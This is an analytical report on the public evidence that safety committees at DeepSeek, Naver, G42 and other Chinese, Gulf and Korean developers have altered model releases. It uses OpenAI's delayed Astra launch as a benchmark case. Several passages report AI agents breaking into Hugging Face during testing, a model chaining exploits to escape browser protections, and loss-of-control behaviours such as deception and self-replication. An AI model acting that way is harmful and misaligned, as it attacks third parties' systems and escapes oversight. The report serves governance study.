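# Public evidence on whether safety bodies at Chinese, Gulf and Korean AI developers changed releases

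## What would show that a safety body changed a release

After training a model, an AI developer decides whether, when and in what form to release it, which means making it available to people outside the company. A release can take two forms. In a hosted service, the model runs on computers the developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that connects it to their own software. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's learned parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Some developers use both, sometimes for the same model.

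The choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights matters for safety because the developer still controls a hosted service after launch. If people start to misuse it, the developer can add filters, close accounts or switch the model off. With open weights, the developer can delete its own download page but not the copies others have already downloaded. Guardrails, the filters and refusals that limit what a model does for its users, are also weaker for open-weight models. Filters that run on the developer's servers are not included with the weights, and a user with some skill can train away the model's refusals. A safety review of an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication to change anything.

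Several developers have set up safety bodies, which are committees, boards, centres or teams inside the company that review the risks of its models. Typically, engineers test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The safety body compares the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. A framework may contain red lines, which are levels of risk that a released model must not reach. The body then advises management on whether to release the model or, in stronger designs, makes that decision itself.

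China's main AI developers are the specialist companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai and the internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Gulf's main developers are G42, a technology group, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, both in Abu Dhabi. South Korea's are the internet companies Naver and Kakao and the electronics groups LG and Samsung. DeepSeek, Naver and G42 have safety bodies with some written authority over releases, but that authority may go unused for years, and outsiders can observe its use only if a release changes.

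### How a release can change

There are five main ways in which a review could alter a release, and they differ a good deal in how visible they are.

- Delay: the developer launches later than it had planned. Outsiders can recognise this only if they know the planned date.
- Withholding: a finished model, or its weights, never leaves the company. Unless somebody mentions it, nobody outside knows that there was anything to withhold.
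- Staging: the developer opens access in steps, for example to selected testers before the public, or as a hosted service before open weights. Everyone can see the steps, but companies also stage releases because they are short of computing power or want to sell access first.
- Removal of a capability: the developer trains an ability out of the model or blocks it with guardrails. Moonshot has released one model in weakened form. Outsiders depend on the developer's own description here, or on testers who can compare versions.
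- Withdrawal after launch: users notice at once. For open weights it comes too late to do much good.

A change of any of these kinds is only initial evidence. Assessing each case also requires knowing whether the release differed from what the developer would otherwise have done, whether the developer gave safety as its reason, and whether anything shows that a safety body caused the change.

A release can change without a safety body having caused the change. A model may arrive late because the developer lacked chips, because the model performed badly, or because the developer was waiting for the state pre-release review, the tests and filing that Chinese rules require before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Even when safety was the reason, the decision may have come from the chief executive, a lawyer or the engineers who ran the tests. A committee that approves a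 delay after management has already decided on it has not changed the release. To show that a safety body did change a release, an outsider would want something like a published recommendation that management then followed, minutes of the meeting, or an account from someone who was at the meeting.

### OpenAI's slowdown of Astra

An American case from the summer of 2026 shows what a visible intervention looks like. OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff rate dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a goal. If a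 model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios, for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. OpenAI's own post did not mention a delay.

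Eleven days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company cited the finding about Astra and a July incident in which AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Astra was not involved in that attack.

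By 1 September 2026, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, further tests had persuaded the company that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. As evidence of better safeguards, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

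OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and described the added safeguards in its *Safety overview* (2026). According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations had access first, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow over the coming days. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the strongest cyber capabilities would initially be available only to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme.

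So the release changed in at least three ways: OpenAI delayed it, staged it and restricted one of the model's capabilities. The restriction is the easiest to confirm, since ordinary customers could run into it. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The delay is harder to measure because OpenAI had published no launch date for Astra. The 27 days are only the time between two announcements. A spokesperson told Forlini only that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

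OpenAI explicitly gave safety as the reason. It named the risk, published the threshold and described some of the tests. One test used 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, Astra built a chain of attacks that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

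The reasons for the delay were nonetheless mixed. The spokesperson attributed the lost weeks first to the general pause after the Hugging Face attack and then to extra time spent on making the launch safe. Both are matters of safety, but only the finding about Astra is an example of pre-release review serving its purpose, because a test result changed plans before the model had done any damage. There may have been other motives too. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that he thought the effort was legitimate, but also that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A purely cynical reading is less plausible because OpenAI held back the features that cyber defence customers want most, even though, according to Forlini, it regards sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

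Whether a safety body caused any of this is a separate question. OpenAI has two candidates. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards, which management can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee supervises those decisions. Descriptions of the committee's power vary. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the committee's newest appointment, credited the committee with a greater power, the final say over releases such as Astra.

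OpenAI mentioned neither body in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, and always described the actions as the company's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model card that describes the model's abilities, tests and limits, likewise presents the finding with the words "we determined". The Safety Advisory Group probably took part, because the framework gives it that job, but this is an inference from the rules. The public record would look much the same if Sam Altman, the chief executive, or the security engineers had made the decision and the two bodies had merely agreed. When the interviewer asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or modified a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

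Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the committee six days after Astra's launch, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". This comes close to saying that it doesn't matter who made a decision so long as the company acts safely. The standard is sound for judging a company's conduct, but it does not help much with predicting what the company will do next time. A chief executive who slows one model may hurry the next, whereas a committee that has stopped a release against management's wishes has shown that it can do so.

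The case also depends heavily on Astra being a hosted model. OpenAI could give the full cyber capabilities to only one group of customers at first, watch what happened, and widen access later. A developer that publishes open weights cannot choose which users get which capabilities, so it has to weaken the model itself, withhold the weights, or accept the risk.

### How much silence proves

Cases like Astra are rare. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described it as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. For most developers, outsiders can see a list of releases but know of no intervention in any of them. How strongly this suggests that their safety bodies do nothing depends on how likely outsiders would have been to hear of an intervention.

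Suppose that a safety body alters a share *a* of the releases it reviews, and that a share *d* of those alterations becomes public. For any one release, the chance of an alteration that outsiders hear about is *a* × *d*, and the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − *ad*. Over *n* releases, the chance of hearing nothing at all is

(1 − *ad*)^*n*.

If a safety body alters one release in twenty (*a* = 0.05) and one alteration in five becomes public (*d* = 0.2), as at a secretive firm, the chance that no alteration becomes public across 20 releases is (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)^20, or about 0.82. At an open firm, where nine in ten alterations become public (*d* = 0.9), the chance is about 0.40. These rates are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

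Suppose an outsider initially thinks it equally likely that a safety body alters one release in twenty and that it never alters any. After 20 releases with no public sign of a change, the outsider should still put the chance that the body alters releases at about 45% if the firm is secretive. The chance falls to about 28% if the firm is open, because an open firm is more likely to disclose a change.

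Hearing nothing is stronger evidence against frequent intervention than against rare intervention. The table shows the chance of hearing nothing over 20 releases for some other invented values of *a*.

| Share of releases altered (*a*) | Secretive firm (*d* = 0.2) | Open firm (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | below 0.0001 |

Even at a secretive firm, a safety body that changed half of all releases would probably have left some public trace within 20 releases. A body that changed only one or two of the 20 could easily leave none. For the secretive firm in the top row, the chance of finding no trace would fall below 5% only after about 300 releases, compared with 66 for the open firm.

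The formula assumes that releases are independent, but the same people apply the same habits of secrecy each time. Suppose there is a four-in-five chance that a firm never discloses a change and a one-in-five chance that it always does. The average *d* is still 0.2, but the chance of seeing no disclosed change over 20 releases rises from 0.82 to 0.87. A record with no disclosed changes is therefore even less informative than the formula suggests.

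*d* also varies within each firm. It is close to one for the withdrawal of a popular service and close to zero for a model that nobody outside the firm knew about. It is also lower for the safety body's role than for the change itself, because a company can announce a delay without saying who asked for it. An outsider who counted only releases that a safety body demonstrably changed would have to count Astra as another silent release.

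## Release powers written into company rules

DeepSeek, Naver and G42 have each published rules that tie a model's release to a safety review. The rules differ mainly in what triggers a restriction and who decides on it.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on 3 December 2026. 赵 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that it summarises an internal framework, so the full rules may contain more. The policy covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. DeepSeek uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Its examples include self-replication, deception, power-seeking and building new AI models without human direction.

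Before a release, DeepSeek tests in each of the four areas what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek tests inclination separately because it distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to, as 刘 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Whether safeguards are sufficient differs between a hosted service and open weights, so DeepSeek assesses the two separately, and approval for one does not apply to the other.

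The tests place the model in a tier, L1, L2 or L3, for each risk area. DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest one that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which their developers offer only through controlled access. If *c* is the new model's level in one area, *o* that of the strongest open-weight model and *f* that of the leading closed models, the tiers are:

- L1: *c* < *o*
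- L2: *o* ≤ *c* < *f*
- L3: *c* ≥ *f*

A model's overall ranking is not a factor because, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, a model that trails the leaders on average may still be among the most dangerous in a single area.

Because DeepSeek ranks its models against other companies' models, a model's tier can change while the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model, which makes it L2. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs special approval. The argument for such a rule is that a release adds little danger when everyone can already download something more capable, but several developers following the same rule could raise the level of freely available capability step by step, without any single release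 looking like much of a change.

DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the company's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to a danger, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. This analysis compares the model with a fixed level of danger instead of with its rivals.

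A relative rule can also be strict. If DeepSeek's published model is the strongest open-weight model in some area, any better successor starts at L2. The upper boundary depends on which closed models DeepSeek can use for comparison. A developer that could compare its model only with the restricted version of Astra would reach L3 sooner than one that knew Astra's full capabilities.

### One model through the approvals

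Take a new DeepSeek model that rates L2 for cyberattacks and L1 elsewhere. The scores below are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological hazards | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits. In a real classification, the tier could therefore depend on which tests the evaluators trust when the results disagree.

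In the three L1 areas, the model can pass under standard procedures, both as a hosted service and as open weights. Because of the model's cyberattack rating, however, DeepSeek must carry out the red-line analysis before it can release the weights. For its red-line categories, the policy refers to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

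DeepSeek must then reduce the risk, preferably with measures that still work after release, which rules out relying on server-side filters. Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts longer, as does training the model to refuse, though to a lesser degree. DeepSeek also counts its licence and acceptable-use terms as safeguards. These are weak protection, because the company publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and terms of use are unlikely to deter somebody planning a cyberattack.

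The next condition is a test without guardrails. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that downstream users could run the model this way. The test applies to all candidates for open-weight release, including those at L1. At L2, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release but does not have to choose one, so it could meet this condition and still publish everything on the same day.

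The last condition is explicit approval from DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The press accounts differ slightly on its scope. 程 lists the approval among the general conditions for L2, whereas 刘 and 赵 mention it only for open weights. If the narrower reading is right, DeepSeek could launch the hosted service before the committee had approved releasing the weights.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with that release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three alternatives: pausing the release, switching to a different version of the model, or removing the dangerous capability.

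Now suppose the same model had scored 90 for cyberattacks, above the leading closed model. That would put it at L3, where DeepSeek may not release the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin (the remaining risk is far enough below the red line) and the company has documented this internally. The committee must also approve the release, as it must for open weights at L2 and above. The ban covers only the weights, so DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model as a hosted service if it judged the risk acceptable with the guardrails on.

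The L3 rule is the strictest part of the policy and the hardest to check. DeepSeek has not said how wide the margin must be, and according to ChinaTechNews, it has not committed to publishing the full analysis. If it released the weights of an L3 model, outsiders would know that the company had found the margin sufficient, but not how wide it was. 程 also lists measuring the margin among the problems that the whole industry has yet to solve.

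### The ethics committee

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee invites outside experts when it needs them. Its task is to supervise and carry out the policy.

The committee must consent before an L2 model's weights are released, which on paper gives it more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations management can reject. But management has seats on the committee, as do the teams that build and sell the models. If each of the seven groups sent one person, the safety team would have one vote in seven. Neither 程 nor 刘 names the members, gives a voting rule or mentions anyone who could overrule a refusal. If most members reported to the chief executive, he might not need to overrule the committee to get a model released.

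DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be organisationally independent of those that manage releases, ChinaTechNews reports. This protects the test results from people with a launch date to meet, but it protects the release decision less, because product and operations staff help to make it.

DeepSeek may also have set up the committee partly because of the law. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations that do ethically sensitive research, including AI research, to set up an ethics committee. The measures prescribe at least seven members, a chair and vice-chairs, which matches DeepSeek's design. A committee set up to comply with a regulation can still do real work, but its existence is weaker evidence of the company's priorities than that of a voluntary committee.

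### What DeepSeek must disclose

DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. In each card, the company must confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy and state which risk areas the evaluation covered. It must also summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision.

DeepSeek's model cards could become the most useful public evidence about the committee. If DeepSeek launched a hosted model without weights and cited a cyberattack rating as the reason, the model card would show both a changed release and a stated safety motive. However, 程's list of required contents does not include the committee's vote, its objections or any changes it asked for. Models that DeepSeek withholds altogether also get no model card.

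On the evening of 1 December, two days before it published the policy, DeepSeek open-sourced a version of DeepInfer, its software for running models, for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源引爆行情，华为昇腾概念股14股涨停* (2026). DeepInfer was already handling user traffic for an existing model, V4.1 Flash, according to 魏's *昇腾产业链批量涨停，订单兑现待验证* (2026). The release does not test the policy because it included no new weights for the committee to approve.

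### Naver's power to delay

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework* in June 2024, a month after it signed the voluntary commitments from the Seoul AI summit. The framework covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. For misuse, Naver asks whether a system serves a general or a special purpose and how much it needs guardrails. If the need is high, Naver withholds deployment until technical and policy measures have reduced the risk.

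The Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss the risks of particular systems, a risk management working group decides which issues to take further, and the board of directors or its risk management committee makes the final decision. The people closest to the models can therefore raise concerns but cannot stop a release themselves, and the board or committee hears only about the cases that the working group passes on.

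A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so it has more authority over management than DeepSeek's committee of employees does. This makes a refusal harder to override under Naver's design. But a board also meets less often and knows less about the models, so it is probably less likely to refuse a release.

Naver issued version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026, so the 2024 wording shows what the company promised at the time but cannot by itself establish that the power to delay still stands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared safety frameworks across companies, found that without change logs and reasons for each change, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. For example, a company could remove a sentence about delay because it has written a more precise rule or because it no longer wants to be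 bound.

### G42's governance board

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) begins with capability thresholds in two areas, biological threats and offensive cyber operations. When a model reaches a threshold, G42 must apply a matching level of safeguards. The framework has one scale for deployment safeguards, such as filters and limits on who may use the model, and another for securing the model's weights.

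The framework also requires G42 to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. Naver's 2024 rule mainly provides for delay, whereas G42 can add protections, narrow the group of users or pause development.

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees this process and reviews risk assessments and decisions to escalate a problem. It is a committee of company officers, not a board of directors, and its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Product teams have no seat on it, so commercial interests are less directly represented than on DeepSeek's committee, but all four members work for the company whose models they review.

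### The written powers compared

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published safety policies. A version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that predates DeepSeek's policy named twelve developers, including Naver and G42 but not Z.ai, Alibaba, Tencent, the Technology Innovation Institute, LG, Samsung or Kakao. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared companies' rules for release decisions. It named a framework for each of five Western developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

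| Developer | Body | Written power over releases | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee | Must approve open weights at L2 and L3 | Management and product staff are members |
| Naver (2024 text) | Board of directors or its risk management committee | Final decision; high-risk systems wait until the risk is lower | Version 2.0 followed in July 2026 |
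| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board | Reviews risk assessments; deployment is restricted if safeguards fall short | All members are company officers |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, Tencent, Technology Innovation Institute, LG, Samsung, Kakao | – | Not on METR's list of twelve policies | The list is older than DeepSeek's policy and covers only published frameworks for severe risks |

The last row is weak evidence of how these seven companies decide on releases. A company may have an internal review it has never described publicly, or may have published rules since METR compiled the list. DeepSeek would have belonged in that row until 3 December.

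### Why a written power may go unused

G42's rules take effect only when a model reaches a capability threshold, so they never require a developer to restrict models that stay below the thresholds. DeepSeek's committee has no vote on releasing the weights of a model rated L1 in all four areas. In such cases, there would be no interventions to record even if everyone followed the rules.

A body may also review many models and approve them all. The rules depend on terms such as "acceptable" risk and a "sufficient" margin, which a committee that wants to approve a model can usually interpret in a way that permits it. Such wording is common in the industry. All the companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

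Commercial pressure makes a lenient reading more likely. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce commitments they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with business interests. The conflict could be sharp for DeepSeek, because open weights are central to its reputation and the policy restricts the weights of the models that would impress people most.

Written rules help outsiders know what to look for. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, along with xAI and the French company Mistral. The December policy came too late to affect that grade, but it makes DeepSeek's future conduct easier to judge. If DeepSeek publishes the weights of a model that outperforms every other open-weight model at cyberattacks, and the model card has no statement about the evaluation, outsiders will be able to see that the company broke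 its own rule.

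## Progress reports to summits, industry alliances and the public

Developers in China, the Gulf and South Korea have made safety promises at an international summit and through a Chinese industry alliance, and some have published accounts of how they keep them. These accounts are a natural place for a company to report that its safety body used its power over a release. The most useful evidence would be a specific release that the company delayed, changed or refused after a review. G42 and Naver have both publicly described their review processes, but neither names such a release.

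### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Five were from China, the Gulf or Korea: Zhipu (now called Z.ai), G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Four more companies joined later, including 01.AI and MiniMax from China, so seven of the twenty signatories listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* are from these regions. The list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot, LG or Kakao. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautioned that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

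In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, the signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, monitor how close their models come to them, and explain how they would keep the risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A company can keep this promise for years without producing any evidence about its releases. The company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The promise covers only frontier models, defined in the text as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Korean or Gulf developer whose best model is less capable than those could reasonably argue that none of its releases has been covered so far.

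Even if a model crossed a threshold, the public might not hear of it. Signatories must be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. In those cases, they should share the details with trusted parties such as their home government. A withheld model fits this exception well, because competitors could learn from the news what the company can build, and thieves could learn that it has something worth stealing.

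### Paris and New Delhi

The commitments' only firm deadline was for each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Naver published its framework eight months early, and G42 (2025) announced its own on 6 February, a few days before the summit. Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on phones and other products. METR lists that framework separately from the ones for severe risks. The other four signatories from the three regions had published nothing that METR counted.

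Two of the seven had met the deadline, compared with ten of the thirteen signatories from elsewhere. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, although both had published some form of framework.

| Signatory | Framework for severe risks by the Paris summit | Later developments |
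|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Still none in July 2026 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | None | Commitments still unfulfilled in autumn 2025 |
| G42 | Published February 2025 | Transparency report in October 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Still on METR's list of companies without one |
| Naver | Published June 2024 | Version 2.0 in July 2026 |
| Samsung | On-device AI only | Still listed separately by METR |

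AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories, including 01.AI and MiniMax, had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

The organisers of the New Delhi summit, held a year after Paris, put other priorities ahead of asking what the frameworks had changed. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from safety towards the spread of AI and its use in economic development. The summit did produce the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presented as a pair of safety commitments. They have little to do with release decisions, however, and a company could fulfil both without disclosing that it had held back a model. Under the first, companies work together on evidence about how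 people use AI, to support policymaking, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns testing AI systems across languages and cultures.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists eleven participants in these commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four Indian developers, but no Chinese, Gulf or Korean company. The list may be incomplete. TIME reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit, perhaps partly because it coincided with Chinese New Year.

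### Zhipu's unpublished framework

A company's account of itself can be wrong even on a simple fact, such as whether it has published a safety framework. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute asked developers about the state of their frameworks and offered four answers, the lowest being that the company had not published one. Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress", according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), but METR listed Zhipu among the companies with no published framework.

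In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's comparison of companies, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), described the framework in the same terms as Zhipu's survey answer, so the institute had probably taken the company's word for it. By July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had changed the entry to "not published" and recommended that Zhipu publish a framework. Zhipu may have meant another document, such as an internal policy or a general statement of principles. Even so, readers of the 2025 comparison would have thought the company had public rules, when nobody outside it could consult them.

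In the same survey, Zhipu reported a written policy of notifying the regulator, but not the public, whenever safety tests put a model above its unacceptable-risk threshold, even if it never releases the model. xAI and OpenAI both answered that they had no written requirement to notify anyone. Under Zhipu's policy, outsiders would not learn that a model had been withheld, and they do not know where the threshold lies because Zhipu has not published a framework.

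Zhipu also answered that, before release, it had trained its model to excel at dangerous tasks to see how far a hostile user could push it. It listed biological, chemical, cyberattack, persuasion and political risks. This demanding test is particularly relevant to open weights, and OpenAI and xAI answered that they did not do it. Zhipu did not report in the survey what the tests found or whether they led it to change the model. When asked about its safety research teams, it said this was confidential.

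### The Chinese industry's own commitments

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 it and sixteen other companies signed equivalent safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a group of Chinese AI companies and research institutes. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw considerable overlap between these commitments and Western companies' promises.

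According to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the signatories, which also included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, undertook to set up safety and risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent and support safety research. The summary contains no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks the developer cannot contain. A signatory could therefore set up a team, run the tests and report accurately on both without ever considering whether to withhold a model.

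In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and several partners presented a successor, the China AI safety commitments framework. It added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CAICT is a state research institute that runs the alliance's secretariat. It said it would work with the signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025).

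AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round and treated compliance as the key sign of how seriously Chinese developers take safety. The absence may matter less than it seems, because on another reading the July text was a plan for future work that no company had yet had a chance to sign. On that reading, DeepSeek was also among the large signatories that disclosed that month how they had carried out the first commitments. If so, companies in the Chinese process reported on implementation seven months after signing, sooner than Zhipu did under the Seoul process.

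Such reports are stronger evidence when they are broken down by company. Suppose CAICT announced that three of the seventeen signatories had delayed a model for safety. An outsider with no other information could put the chance that DeepSeek was one of them at 3/17, or about 18%, but would learn nothing about its ethics committee. A disclosure from DeepSeek that named the model would be much more informative. But even company-by-company reports are weak evidence if companies report only that a team exists and that tests took place. The alliance's commitments ask for both, so every signatory has a reason to report them.

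CAICT is better placed than the public to check companies' disclosures. If it tests models to verify them, as it has promised, it could compare a company's account with the model itself. The public would benefit only if CAICT published the comparison.

### G42's transparency report

When G42 published its framework in February 2025, it promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) followed in October and is the most detailed account from a Gulf developer of how its reviews are supposed to work.

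G42 assesses a project's risks at the concept stage and again before launch. A Review Committee examines most projects, while frontier models and sensitive uses go to a separate committee. If either committee considers the risk too high at the concept stage, the developers must work with G42's responsible AI team to reduce it, and if that fails "the project does not proceed". Before launch, the relevant committee must be satisfied that the developers have dealt with the risks. The Review Committee can ask for modifications or extra safeguards and, in extreme cases, halt a project.

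G42 does not describe any occasion on which its committees reviewed a model, or disclose how many models they reviewed, how many they sent back or whether they stopped any. It does report that 92% of full-time employees had completed basic AI training, that 130 annotators were working in a programme that trains Emiratis, and that the programme had digitised over 70,000 pages of Arabic text. None of its three case studies, which cover the Seoul commitments, the annotator programme and G42's benchmarks for testing Arabic, medical and energy models, follows a model through a review.

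G42 should be able to count its reviews, because it keeps a repository of all models under development, with their risk assessments and updates. Its responsible AI team uses a second repository to look for patterns across assessments. The model repository was "newly established" in October 2025, which may explain why G42 had no totals to offer yet.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the lack of reported interventions means without knowing how many reviews took place. If G42 committed to listing every project its committees changed, and they changed one in five on average, the chance of an empty list would be 64% after two reviews but about 1% after twenty. G42 has neither given the number of reviews nor committed to listing the changes, so outsiders cannot use the lack of reported changes to infer how often its committees intervene.

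The system still seemed new. An Executive Council, which gets its authority from the chief executive, sits above the committees. G42 wrote that the council's terms of reference were in place and that it was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had yet to start its main work. The Frontier AI Governance Board, which the February framework put in charge of frontier models, does not appear under that name. Its duties seem to have passed to the Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee. G42 does not explain the change of name or describe any decision by either body on any model.

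It is also unclear who makes the final decision on projects. The committees assess them, but the responsible AI team must sign them off. A business leader who expects to break the responsible AI policy can apply in advance for an exemption through the company's general risk management process. G42 publishes neither the number of refusals nor the number of exemptions, which would be almost as informative.

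G42 wrote in October 2025 that it "will conduct annual external governance audits", eight months after it first promised external reviews. It named no auditor and reported no findings. Two outside groups, SaferAI and METR, had helped it develop the framework, but that help was not an audit of whether G42 followed it.

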